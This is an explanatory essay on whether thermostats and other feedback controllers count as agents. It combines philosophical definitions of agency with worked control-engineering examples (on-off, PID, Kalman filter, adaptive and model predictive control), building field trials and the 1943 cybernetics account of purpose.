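# Thermostats and Other Simple Feedback Controllers as Borderline Cases of Agency

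## What a thermostat does and why it is hard to classify

A thermostat keeps the temperature of a room, an oven or a water tank near a chosen value. It measures the temperature, compares it with the target, and switches a heater or cooler on or off to close the gap. Philosophers, control engineers and computer scientists often use it as an example when they ask how agents differ from things that events merely happen to. They use "agent" for a system to which one attributes actions and goals, but disagree about what a system must have to justify this. Many proposed definitions require little more than what a thermostat does, yet hardly anyone thinks of a thermostat as an agent.

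### Once round the loop

*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the first chapter of the engineering textbook by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, opens with the example of a household furnace. It is 50°F outside, and the thermostat is set to 55°F until six in the morning, when the setting rises to 65°F. A sensor in the wall unit measures the air temperature, and the unit compares the reading with the setting. Because the room is too cold, the unit opens the gas valve and the furnace lights. Heat now enters the house faster than it leaks out through the walls and roof, so the air warms and the sensor's reading rises, which completes the feedback loop. The furnace runs until the reading is slightly above 65°F, then stays off until it falls slightly below. In a well-insulated house, cooling takes much longer than heating, so the furnace is off most of the time.

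Engineers call the target of 65°F the setpoint. The error signal is the setpoint minus the measured value, so a room at 55°F gives an error of 10 degrees. The controller reads the measurements and sets the actuator, which is the device that can change the measured quantity, here the furnace. The furnace and house together are the plant, the system the controller acts on. Wind, open doors and heat leaks are disturbances. The unit on the wall contains both the sensor and the controller, so people call the two together a thermostat.

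Negative feedback means using the error signal to drive an action that reduces the error. If a thermostat were wired backwards, so that the furnace ran whenever the house was too warm, the same loop would push the temperature further and further from the setpoint. A boiler on a timer has no feedback, because it runs for the set time however warm or cold the house is. Engineers call this open-loop control.

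The textbook shows what feedback is worth with a simplified car on cruise control. One degree of throttle adds 10 mph to the speed, and each one per cent of uphill grade takes 5 mph away. Write r for the desired speed, y for the actual speed, u for the throttle angle and w for the grade. Then:

- without feedback, u = r/10, which gives y = r − 5w
- with feedback, u = 10(r − y), which gives y = (100/101)r − (5/101)w

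With a desired speed of 65 mph, the car without feedback slows to 60 on a one per cent hill. The car with feedback loses only about 0.05 mph to the hill, although its controller has no information about hills. The drawback is a small standing error of about 0.6 mph, even on level road, because this type of controller opens the throttle in proportion to the error, and with no error the throttle would stay closed.

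One further term comes from the study of decision-making. A policy is the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, define it formally as a function from the whole history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. The thermostat's policy needs very little of that generality. With error e and a small margin d, it reads:

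- if e is greater than d, switch the furnace on
- if e is less than −d, switch it off
- otherwise leave it as it is

With a setpoint of 65°F and a margin of one degree, the thermostat turns the furnace on below 64 and off above 66. Between those temperatures, the furnace stays on or off as it was. Whether it was already running is the only fact about the past that the rule uses. Turning the dial changes what the thermostat does next without changing this rule.

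A thermostat regulates the reading at its sensor, and it regulates the room's temperature only to the extent that the reading represents it. If a thermostat set to 68°F is beside a lit fireplace, the fire keeps the sensor warm and the heating off, so a person in the study gets cold. People can also control a reading without controlling what it is meant to measure. The textbook describes a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap while the batch overheated. The employee could have learned what the reading was for, but a thermostat has no way to learn this.

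What counts as "the thermostat" is also a choice. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that its boundary can be drawn in several ways. *Agents and Environments*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook, divides an agent into a controller and a body that carries the sensors and actuators. On that scheme, the candidate agent would be the wall unit together with the furnace, and the switching circuit would be only its controller. In most of the philosophical discussion, "the thermostat" means the wall unit operating in its feedback loop, and the boundary is not specified more precisely.

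### Between a rock and a person

Definitions of agency usually agree about people and rocks but differ about the cases in between, so authors use those cases to test them. Ferrero (2022), in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, starts from the everyday distinction between mere happenings and doings, and observes that borderline cases are hard because they share some features with the clear ones. Quick definitions handle borderline cases poorly. For example, if agency is the capacity to make things happen, the vinegar that curdles milk has it. The distinction also matters in practice, because it would be a mistake to dodge a chasing dog as if it were a flying ball, and only a human pursuer can be asked for a justification.

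A rock rolling downhill is at the lower end of the range of candidate agents. One can say that its goal is to reach the bottom, and Abel and colleagues note that its behaviour alone doesn't rule this out, but one could equally say that its goal is to convince everybody that it is a rock. Ferrero suggests that an account of purpose should probably exclude physical systems that merely drift towards an equilibrium. The thermostat is arguably not such a system, because the furnace holds the house away from equilibrium with the 50°F air outside for as long as the gas lasts.

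A second contrast comes from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*, which calls a system "retargetable" if a tiny change to it would make it converge on a different target. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable because changing a few memory registers gives it a new destination, but a ball in a valley is not, because one must reshape the valley to send the ball somewhere else. By this test the thermostat resembles the robot, since a slight turn of the dial changes the temperature at which the house settles. The thermostat also compensates for some obstacles, such as an open window, by running the furnace longer, whereas a barrier across the slope stops the ball.

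If the furnace breaks down, the thermostat can only keep signaling for heat, while a person in the same cold room can put on a coat, light the fire or call a repairman. Philosophers broadly agree that normally developed human beings are agents, and *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton and colleagues, suggests that they may be the most prototypical example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry distinguishes three cases. A fire is active when it burns a log, ants building a nest act in a sense in which the fire does not, and human beings do some things intentionally, such as going to the store.

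A thermostat is hard to classify because a person can do its job. Someone with a thermometer and a switch could follow the three-line policy all night, and the furnace would behave the same way. Engineers call this manual control and the thermostat's version automatic control, but they draw the same loop diagram for both. Brown University's *Feedback in Instrumentation Systems* notes that physiologists call negative feedback in the body homeostasis, and it regulates blood pressure and blood sugar. The thermostat only maintains a condition and spends hours doing nothing visible, but this does not count against it. Ferrero allows that an agent may aim to keep things as they are, and may exercise its agency by monitoring events while ready to intervene. If the person with the switch acts and the thermostat does not, the difference must lie in something other than when each switches the furnace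 on and off.

### Three claims that cannot all stand

The difficulty comes down to three claims, each plausible when taken alone:

1. An agent is whatever senses its surroundings and acts on them towards a goal.
2. A thermostat senses its surroundings and acts on them towards a goal.
3. A thermostat is not an agent.

Definitions like the one in the first claim are common. Wiggins, in *Intelligent Agents*, a lecture at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), by Martin Biehl, adds goals but allows any goals, and calls this a very weak definition. The claim that a thermostat satisfies such a definition seems to be plain description, since a thermostat has a sensor, a gas valve and a setpoint, but one could dispute whether the setpoint is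 a goal. On the claim that a thermostat is not an agent, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) write in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that most people would intuitively not want to call it a true agent. They cite no survey for this, so it is best read as a report of how the word is ordinarily used.

The first two claims together imply that a thermostat is an agent, so a consistent position has to give something up.

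One answer is to accept that the thermostat is an agent, but a degenerate one, in the sense that a point is a circle of radius zero. It meets the definition but lacks nearly everything that makes typical agents interesting. Wiggins takes this view and lists thermostats as agents alongside robots and people. On this view, people are reluctant to call a thermostat an agent because it is dull, and their reluctance is not evidence about what agents are. The answer is simple and consistent, but it risks making the definition too broad to distinguish agents from anything else. Poole and Mackworth's list of possible agents includes a person, a dog, a worm and a lamp.

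Another answer is to keep denying that the thermostat is an agent and add a requirement to the definition that it fails to meet. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) accepts that the setpoint gives the thermostat a minimal mandate, but finds that it only compares the current temperature with the setpoint, without appraising significance, and so classes it as a "delegated system" rather than a delegated agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) sets aside the broad, metaphorical sense in which a thermostat is "agent-like" and reserves agency for systems that deliberate with a model. Kagan and colleagues propose, as a necessary condition, that a system's own activity should change the rule by which it transforms its inputs. *Discovering Agents* looks for a policy that would adapt if its actions came to have different consequences. An existing thermostat fails that test,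 but the thermostat taken together with its creation process passes, because designers who knew of a change in the heater would have built the device differently.

These thresholds do not coincide. A machine that deliberates with a model but never revises its rule would meet one and fail another. Anyone who defends a particular condition needs a reason for it other than that it excludes thermostats. The conditions can also be hard to apply. Kagan and colleagues list the classical on/off thermostat among memoryless systems, but they place the "bang-bang" thermostat, whose output is also only fully on or fully off, one class higher, among systems with an internal state. A stricter version of the threshold answer is to dispute the second claim instead, accepting the definition but denying that the thermostat has a goal, on the ground that the goal belongs to the householder who set the dial.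 Biehl notes that stronger definitions do require goals to be in some way intrinsic to the agent.

The remaining answer defines agency as a matter of degree, so that a system is an agent to the extent that it senses and acts towards a goal, and a thermostat is one to a very slight extent. On this view, "a thermostat is not an agent" is a loose way of saying that it has very little agency, much as people call a man with a few hairs bald. Flint describes a sequence of systems from the ball in the valley, which withstands few kinds of disturbance, to a ball attended by a robot, which withstands many. A forum reply to *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* calls this an open research problem and gives a similar answer, that a system is more optimiser-like the more reliably it converges on its target from different starting points and past different obstacles.

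The degree answer is easy to confuse with the degenerate-agent answer because both attribute some agency to the thermostat. But the degenerate-agent answer still draws a boundary around agency, which can exclude the rock, whereas a scale such as Flint's gives the rolling ball a small value. Ferrero asks whether richer kinds of agency add capacities to simpler kinds or transform the capacities that were already there. If they transform them, a thermostat and a person may not belong on a single scale.

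### Goals, representation and consciousness

Some of the disagreement arises because people treat different questions as one. Kagan and colleagues list features that authors have used to define agency, including goal-directedness, a first-person perspective, and the ability to model one's own activity or environment. A thermostat might have one of these without the others.

Whether a thermostat acts for a goal depends on how its behaviour is organised and where its setpoint comes from. Whether it represents anything depends on whether an inner state, such as the position of a switch, can stand for the room being too cold, or even amount to a belief that it is, as the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed. Answering yes to one question does not settle the other. An ordinary thermometer carries information about the temperature but has no goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's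 *Agency* entry describes an account of "minimal agency" by Barandiaran and colleagues on which bacteria act towards the goal of their own continued existence without any mental representation of it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett deliberately takes the two questions together in his intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, but critics of the stance would keep them separate.

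Whether there is anything it is like to be a thermostat is a further question, about consciousness. Elisabeth Pacherie's *Agency* first considers the minimal conditions for simple behaviour to count as agency, then takes up conscious agency as a separate topic. The discussion below keeps the two separate as well, and covers only the questions about goals and representation.

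## From the on-off switch to controllers that plan

Engineers have built controllers that keep a running total of past errors, estimate quantities no sensor measures, revise their own settings, or plan a day ahead. Any of them could do a thermostat's job. Comparing how they would heat the same room makes their differences definite enough to use in testing a proposed condition for agency.

The room below is an illustration, with round numbers that come from no real building. Warming it by 1°C takes 2 kWh of heat. It loses 0.2 kW for every degree by which it is warmer than the outdoors. The heater supplies up to 5 kW, the outdoor temperature is 0°C and the setpoint is 20°C. Write T for the room temperature, T_out for the outdoor temperature and u for the heater setting, from 0 (off) to 1 (full power). With time in hours, the room obeys:

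2 dT/dt = 5u − 0.2(T − T_out)

The right-hand side is the heater's output minus the heat lost to the outdoors, and the difference warms or cools the room. Holding 20°C takes 4 kW, so u must average 0.80. At full power the room would level off at 25°C, and with the heater off it would drift down to 0°C. In both cases the temperature covers about 63 per cent of the remaining distance every ten hours. From here on, the plant stays the same and only the rule for choosing u changes.

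### The switch and its one bit of memory

The ordinary thermostat is an on-off, or bang-bang, controller. With a band of one degree on either side of a 20°C setpoint, it switches the heater on at 19°C and off at 21°C. The equation gives 10 ln(6/4), or about 4.05 hours, for the room to warm from 19°C to 21°C, and 10 ln(21/19), or about 1.0 hour, for it to cool back to 19°C. Warming takes longer because at 20°C the heater supplies only 1 kW more than the room loses, while with the heater off the room loses 4 kW.

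A narrower band would hold the temperature more closely, but the heater would switch more often. At ±0.1°C it would run for 24 minutes and stay off for 6, and at ±0.01°C it would run for 2.4 minutes and stay off for 36 seconds. With no band, tiny fluctuations in the reading would switch the heater on and off so often that the relay would soon wear out. Engineers call the use of two switching points hysteresis.

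The band also gives the thermostat its only memory, a single bit that records whether the heater was already running. That bit is the thermostat's state as Lee and Seshia define the term in *Introduction to Embedded Systems*: an encoding of everything about a system's past that affects how it reacts to present or future inputs.

### Proportional, integral and derivative action

A proportional controller sets the heater's power in proportion to the error. Let u = 20 − T, limited to between 0 and 1, so the heater runs at half power at 19.5°C and full power at 19°C or below. The cycling stops, but the room never reaches 20°C. It settles where the heater's output equals the leak, 5(20 − T) = 0.2T, which gives 19.23°C. If the outdoor temperature drops to −2°C, the room settles at 19.15°C. This is the same standing error as in the cruise-control example.

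Raising the gain, the factor that multiplies the error, shrinks the offset. With u = 10(20 − T) the room settles at 19.92°C, but the heater goes from off to full power within a tenth of a degree and behaves almost like a switch. High gain causes worse problems in systems that respond with more delay. Åström and Murray (2020) simulate a process with three successive lags in *Feedback Systems*. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50, 33 and 17 per cent of the requested change, but the oscillations grow as the gain rises, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable.

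The proportional controller keeps the temperature steadier than the switch does, but it has less memory. Its output depends only on the current reading, so it does not store even one bit from earlier readings.

Operators of early controllers removed the offset by hand. They added a constant to the output, the "reset value", and adjusted it until the error disappeared. In the example room, u = 0.80 + (20 − T) holds exactly 20°C when it is 0°C outside. At −2°C the room settles at 19.92°C, and somebody has to adjust the constant again. An integral term automates the adjustment. With e for the error, the rule becomes:

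u = kp e + ki ∫ e dt

Here kp and ki are fixed gains, and the integral is a running total of the error. Each hour the room is one degree too cold adds one degree-hour to the total, and each hour it is one degree too warm subtracts one. While the room is below 20°C, the total keeps rising, which pushes the heater's output up. The controller has no outdoor sensor, but its output settles at 0.80 when it is 0°C outside and at 0.88 when it is −2°C, with the room at 20°C both times.

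Åström and Murray prove the general result in a few lines. If the output and the error have both settled to constant values, the error must be zero, because otherwise its integral would keep changing and the output would change with it. The proof assumes that an equilibrium exists, but it does not assume that the plant is known or linear.

Integral action adds a single stored number, the running total of the error. Some authors would call that number a model of the heat loss, though whether it is one depends on what counts as a model. The total can also make the controller overheat the room. Below −5°C outdoors, even full power cannot hold 20°C, so the error persists and the total keeps growing while the heater is already at its limit. When the weather turns mild, the room stays too warm until the total has run down. Engineers call this windup, and practical controllers stop the total from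 growing once the heater reaches its maximum.

Derivative action adds a term proportional to the rate at which the error is changing. Together with the proportional term it can be written kp(e + Td de/dt), where the bracketed part is a straight-line forecast of the error a time Td ahead. Suppose the setpoint is 20°C, the room is at 19.5°C and Td is half an hour. If the room is warming by 0.5°C an hour, the forecast error is 0.25°C. If an open window is cooling the room by 2°C an hour, the forecast error is 1.5°C, and the controller supplies much more heat at the same reading. Derivative action also amplifies sensor noise. Its forecast is a prediction in a thin sense, since it extends the recent trend without any description of the room, the heater or the weather.

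A controller with all three terms is a PID controller, and very few industrial controllers are more elaborate. Åström and Murray cite a survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97 per cent of the regulatory controllers used PID. In a survey of boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, 94.4 per cent of controllers had only the proportional and integral terms, and 3.7 per cent had all three.

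### Estimating the state of the room

Sensors are noisy, and some important quantities, such as the heat stored in a room's walls, may have no sensor. A state estimator keeps a running estimate of such quantities. For each reading, the best-known estimator, the Kalman filter, first uses the equation for the room to predict the temperature, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the reading. It moves the prediction further when the reading is more reliable relative to the prediction.

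Suppose the prediction is 20.0°C with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, and the sensor, whose standard deviation is 0.4 degrees, reads 20.5°C. The filter gives the reading a weight of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16), or 0.2, so the new estimate is 20.1°C. A PID controller would have taken 20.5°C as the true temperature. According to Åström and Murray, controllers with an estimator predict from a mathematical model of the plant, while the PID controller's derivative term only extrapolates from what the sensor measured.

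Engineers usually pair the filter with optimal linear feedback. In the example room the rule is u = 0.80 + K(20 − T̂), where T̂ is the estimated temperature. The designer chooses K to minimise the total over time of (T − 20)² + (u − 0.80)², which penalises both temperature errors and departures from the steady heater setting. For this room the best K is 0.96, close to the gain of 1 used above. "Optimal" describes how the designer chose K, and guessing 0.96 would have produced the same rule. The optimisation happens once, before installation, and the running controller only adds and multiplies.

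### Adaptive and dual control

All the controllers described so far have fixed parameters. If a builder removes some insulation and the heat loss rises from 0.2 to 0.24 kW per degree, the Kalman filter keeps using the old value in its predictions. An adaptive controller would update that value. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the idea to Drenick and Shahbender, who in 1957 defined an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Many rival definitions followed, which differed over what adapts, in response to what, how fast, and from whose viewpoint. The practical motive was to improve autopilots, because an autopilot with fixed gains flies an aircraft well only in a small range of conditions.

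An early method, the MIT rule of 1958, puts a second loop around the ordinary one. The inner loop controls the plant. The outer loop compares the plant's output with the output that a well-behaved system would have given, and changes a controller parameter θ according to:

dθ/dt = −k e ∂e/∂θ

Here e is the difference between the two outputs, and k sets the speed of adjustment. The rule moves θ in the direction that would reduce the squared difference. It can make the system unstable if the adjustment lags too far behind the error. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe how this problem led engineers to derive adjustment rules from proofs of stability instead.

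The self-tuning regulator takes a different route. DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2026), a university lecture, describes it as a combination of an identification algorithm, a design method and a controller. In the example room it would work like this:

1. Fit the heat loss and heat capacity to the recent record of temperatures and heater settings.
2. Compute new gains as if the fitted values were the true ones, an assumption called certainty equivalence.
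3. Run the heater with the new gains, and return to step 1 as readings come in.

This adds learning, in the sense that the rule that maps readings to heater settings itself changes. After the builder's visit, the same reading can lead to a different output than before. Some adaptive controllers can even recover when a heater's effect is reversed. A controller may also learn only at the start. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019) describes automatic tuning of PID controllers in which a relay drives the plant during a tuning phase, after which the settings stay fixed.

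The word "adaptation" causes some confusion here because biologists use it for disturbance rejection by ordinary feedback. They say that the eye adapts to changing light, and they call feedback with integral action "perfect adaptation". The gains in such a loop need not change. In the heater example, the integral term raises the output from 0.80 to 0.88 under the same policy.

Unlike a fixed controller, a learning controller may also have to disturb the temperature it is meant to hold steady, because it needs data about the room. Suppose the self-tuning regulator holds the room at exactly 20°C with the heater at 0.80. It can calculate the heat loss, since 4 kW balances a difference of 20 degrees, but not the heat capacity, because the temperature never changes. If it switched the heater off for a quarter of an hour, the room would start to cool at 2°C an hour and lose about half a degree.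 Dividing the 4 kW heat loss by that initial rate gives the capacity, 2 kWh per degree. A controller that only corrected errors would not collect this information, because doing so makes the room slightly less comfortable for the occupants.

Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, analysed this conflict in 1960 under the name of dual control. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, he held that the right action for an uncertain system combines probing, which improves the controller's estimates, with caution, which keeps the plant stable while those estimates are poor. The controller has to probe enough to learn about the system without spoiling the control. Wittenmark (2002) reports in *Adaptive dual control* that the optimal balance is intractable to compute, so engineers approximate it. Many start from a cautious controller and add active probing, for instance through an extra term in its loss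 function.

Probing a system to refine a controller's model can raise production costs. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a heating-plant controller that begins by probing the plant in this way, giving less weight to production cost while it does so. Its production cost over a day was about €7,208, 3.3 per cent less than under a rule-based strategy but slightly more than under a controller that had the correct model from the start.

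### Planning over a moving horizon

None of the rules above chooses the heater setting by comparing alternative courses of action for the coming night. Model predictive control does this every time it acts. It needs a model of the plant, a forecast of the disturbances, limits on the actuator and a cost function. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, give a simple example of a cost function, the squared distance from the target plus the squared control effort, summed over the horizon. For the example room, with hourly steps and a horizon of 24 hours, the problem is to choose the settings u₀ to u₂₃ that minimise:

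J = Σ [(Tₖ₊₁ − 20)² + r uₖ²], for k = 0 to 23

The number r says how much heating effort matters compared with comfort. The choice is subject to two constraints:

- Tₖ₊₁ = 0.905Tₖ + 0.095(25uₖ + T_out,ₖ), which is the equation for the room over one hour
- 0 ≤ uₖ ≤ 1, because the heater cannot cool the room or exceed 5 kW

The controller solves this problem, applies only u₀, and discards the remaining 23 settings. An hour later it takes a new reading and a new forecast, shifts the horizon forward by an hour, and solves the problem again. Engineers call this a receding horizon. The controller still works by feedback, since each new plan starts from the temperature the room actually reached.

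Suppose the forecast is for an outdoor temperature of 0°C until 10 p.m., −10°C until 6 a.m., and 0°C after that. At −10°C the heater cannot hold the room at 20°C, because at full power the room would level off at 15°C. A controller with proportional and integral terms starts the night with the room at 20°C and goes to full power soon after 10 p.m., but the room falls to about 17.2°C by 6 a.m. If r is small enough to ignore, the predictive controller's best plan is to go to full power at about 6:30 p.m. The room is then at about 21.5°C when the cold arrives and about 17.9°C by 6 a.m. This plan makes the evening too warm but nearly halves the squared temperature error summed over the whole episode.

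The predictive controller preheats the room because the forecast is for a night too cold for its heater to hold 20°C. Its cost function contains no instruction to preheat, and a 6 kW heater, which could hold 20°C all night, would make preheating pointless. At 21.2°C the predictive controller runs the heater at full power, while the on-off thermostat and the proportional controller, which react to the current error, would both have it off. If a revised forecast at eight o'clock put the night at −4°C, the next plan would drop the preheating and let the room drift back to 20°C.

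Predictive control adds prediction many steps ahead and optimisation while the controller runs. The behaviour does not require the running optimisation, since engineers can sometimes solve the problem for every possible situation beforehand and install the answers as a table.

### Learning without planning, planning without learning

The features these controllers add to the on-off switch are largely independent of one another, so it is hard to rank the controllers from simplest to most sophisticated and look for the point where agency begins.

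| Controller | Keeps from past readings | Looks ahead | Revises its own parameters | Optimises while running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off with a band | one bit | no | no | no |
| Proportional | nothing | no | no | no |
| Proportional and integral | a running total | no | no | no |
| PID | a running total and the recent trend | along a straight line | no | no |
| Kalman filter with optimal feedback | an estimate of the state | one step, from a model | no | no |
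| Self-tuning regulator | estimates of the plant's parameters | not necessarily | yes | in some designs, to compute its gains |
| Predictive, fixed model | nothing, if sensors show the full state | many steps, from a model | no | yes |
| Predictive, learned model | estimates of the plant's parameters | many steps, from a model | yes | yes |

A self-tuning regulator whose inner loop is an ordinary proportional-integral controller would adapt after the builder removed the insulation, but it wouldn't preheat the room before a cold night. A predictive controller with a fixed model would preheat, but by the wrong amount once the insulation was gone. Its hourly readings would correct part of the error, but it would start the next cold night with the same outdated estimate of heat loss. Each controller has an ability the other lacks, so neither simply ranks higher. Memory doesn't follow the ranking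 either. If a sensor measures the full state of the room, the predictive controller needs only the current reading, the forecast and its fixed model, so it may retain less information about the past than the on-off switch does.

Feldbaum's dual control requires a controller to consider, when it plans, how its actions will improve its later estimates. A controller can learn and plan without doing this. It may plan each day with its current model and update the model from whatever data the day produces, without ever acting in order to learn.

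### Predictive and learned control in real buildings

Mulayim and colleagues compared a planner that did not learn with one that did, in an occupied 208 m² house from the 1920s in West Lafayette, Indiana. The house had a heat pump with electric resistance backup. Both controllers planned 24 hours ahead in hourly steps and described the house with an equation much like the one for the example room, with extra terms for sunshine and heat stored in the building's mass. By the non-learning controller's estimate, the house had about three times the example room's heat capacity and two and a half times its heat loss to the outdoors.

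The predictive controller used a fixed model of the house, built from a month of earlier data. Its cost function added the price of electricity, a charge for peak demand and a penalty for each degree-hour away from the occupants' target. Every twelve hours it reset this penalty by simulating the house with several candidate values and choosing the lowest that kept predicted dissatisfaction below 10 per cent. Anyone who counts this as learning would have to say what the controller learned, since neither its model of the house nor the procedure for setting the penalty ever changed.

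The other controller used reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its policy to increase a numerical reward. It started by imitating the house's existing controller, then updated its model and the weights in its cost function, normally once a day. It did not explore, and its training data came from a period of mostly constant setpoints, which the researchers think made the house harder to model, as with the example room that never leaves 20°C. During the trial, its estimate of how much sunshine warms the house drifted below zero, which would mean that sunlight cooled the house.

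After excluding incomplete days, the researchers had 23 days of data for each controller, from early 2023 and early 2025, and 65 days with neither running. Adjusted for outdoor temperature, the fixed-model controller used 18.1 per cent less heat pump energy than the baseline (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 30.9), and the learning controller used 20.9 per cent less (2.6 to 38.3). Part of the saving came from a colder house. The average indoor temperature was 19.9°C under the baseline, 19.1°C under the fixed-model controller and 18.3°C under the learning controller, which drew three complaints of discomfort. After the researchers also adjusted for indoor temperature, the savings were 11.3 per cent for the fixed-model controller and 8.0 per cent for the learning controller, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that both kinds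 of controller can work in a home, but it covered only one house in different winters, so it is weak evidence about which is better.

A smaller trial tested whether a predictive controller responds to a stated tolerance for discomfort. In *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026), the user sets a budget for how far and how long the temperature may stray outside the comfort limits. The controller ran in an occupied home for three six-day periods in 2026. With a small budget, it heated often and kept the temperature close to the lower limit. It hardly heated during the last three days with a larger budget, though the weather was mild by then. Because the weather differed between runs, the trial does not show how much energy the larger budget saved.

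Such trials remain uncommon. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of controllers for heating, ventilation and air conditioning, cites Wang and Hong's finding that only 11 per cent of the reinforcement-learning studies they examined had reached a real building. It also describes a learned controller that Silvestri and colleagues developed on a simplified thermal model and then ran in a real building for a two-month cooling season. The controller improved temperature control by 68 per cent over the best rule-based controller without using more energy. Cost is one obstacle to wider use. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up their controllers in another house would take six to nine days of an engineer's time, and a single day can cost as much as several years of energy savings.

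In the Indiana house, both controllers ran the heat pump through an ordinary wall thermostat. Each sent it a new setpoint every hour, rounded to the nearest half degree. The thermostat had its own sensor, in a different place from the one the controllers used, and it often stopped the heating before the house had received the planned amount of energy.

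## Purpose defined as negative feedback

Feedback controllers, from the on-off switch to the predictive controller, all correct errors. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow (1943) argued that a machine that does this has a purpose. They wanted to defend teleology, the study of ends and purposes, which scientists distrusted because it seemed to let a future state cause a present one. With negative feedback, the present error guides the behaviour, so no future state has to cause it.

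"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" grew out of Wiener's wartime work with Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where a plane would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, notes that negative feedback was already familiar from governors and domestic thermostats. The new step was to apply it to machines, animals and humans alike, in the field that became known as cybernetics.

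### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues described a system only by its input and output, ignoring what it is made of and how it works. By this method, a thermostat and a person with a thermometer and a switch are classed as behaving alike. The classification consists of four questions, each of which arises only if the answer to the previous one is yes.

| Question | Example of yes | Example of no |
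|---|---|---|
| Is the object the source of the energy in its output? (active or passive) | a torpedo under its own power | a thrown stone, a soaring bird |
| Can one interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? (purposeful or not) | a target-seeking torpedo | a roulette wheel, a clock |
| Do signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is going on? (feedback or not) | a target-seeking torpedo | a snake striking at a frog |
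| Does the behaviour anticipate where the goal will be? (predictive or not) | a cat running to where the mouse will be | an amoeba following a source |

A machine can serve a purpose without behaving purposefully. A clock, for example, serves its makers' purpose, but its hands do not move towards any final condition.

The paper never mentions thermostats, and whether one counts as active or passive depends on what is included in the system. The wall unit alone is passive because, like a soaring bird, it controls energy that stays outside it. The unit together with a furnace and its oil tank is active. An electric heater is a doubtful case, since its energy comes straight from the mains. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early retrospective on the theory, treats signals in closed paths, rather than energy, as what mattered.

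Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of a goal fits a torpedo better than a thermostat. They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo hitting a ship meets this definition, but 65°F is not a place, and a thermostat never finishes keeping a room at that temperature. They also describe teleological behaviour more simply, as behaviour controlled by the difference between the present state and the goal state. That description fits a thermostat exactly, and *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) lists thermostats as an example.

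The on-off thermostat belongs with the amoeba because it has feedback but no prediction. A PID controller belongs in the predictive branch because it makes a straight-line forecast. Rosenblueth and colleagues also rank predictions by order. A cat chasing a mouse has to foresee only the mouse's path, while a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. A model predictive controller resembles the thrower, since it forecasts both the weather and the room's response. The classification has no branch for learning, so it does not distinguish a self-tuning regulator from a fixed one, or set apart Ross Ashby's homeostat, a machine intended to model adaptation.

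The paper is inconsistent about whether purpose requires feedback. It states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet it counts the snake's strike, which is too fast to correct, as purposeful but without feedback. Nahas suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two senses: a signal from the goal sets off the strike, but such signals keep guiding the movement only in teleological behaviour. A boiler controlled only by a timer has feedback in neither sense, because the room's temperature doesn't affect when it runs.

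Medicine provided the best evidence that the comparison of machines with organisms was more than a metaphor. Wiener and Bigelow had noticed that a badly damped feedback machine overshoots its target, overcorrects, and swings more and more widely. According to Nahas, Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients did the same when they tried to pick up a pencil. Rosenblueth answered at once that they did, often after injury to the cerebellum, and that doctors called it purpose tremor. The three suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The similarity supports the idea that arms and servomechanisms share a form of control, but it is weaker support for the idea that having a purpose consists in that form of control.

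### Taylor's objections and the reply

The October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science published the philosopher Richard Taylor's attack on the paper, a reply by two of its authors and a rejoinder by Taylor. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) first objected that the definitions excluded almost nothing. If behaviour is any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, a still object "behaves" when other things move around it. The word "correlation" did little to narrow the definition of a goal, because it ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation.

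Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A furnace that runs all evening leaves behind a warm room, a hot flue and burnt gas. An observer who calls the warm room the goal may simply know what householders want. Feedback offers a partial answer. Cooling the room makes the furnace run longer, whereas a different meter reading for the gas already burnt would not change when it runs. The temperature therefore has a special role in the process, whatever the householder wants.

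In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to nearly everything in their earlier paper but offered no account of purpose himself. *The Things We Do*, a book on purposeful behaviour, quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road. They asked what difference it would make to the analysis whether a human driver or a mechanism steered it. It may make no difference to predicting where the car will go, but it would matter a great deal in deciding whether to charge anyone with attempted murder, so the example settles less than they hoped.

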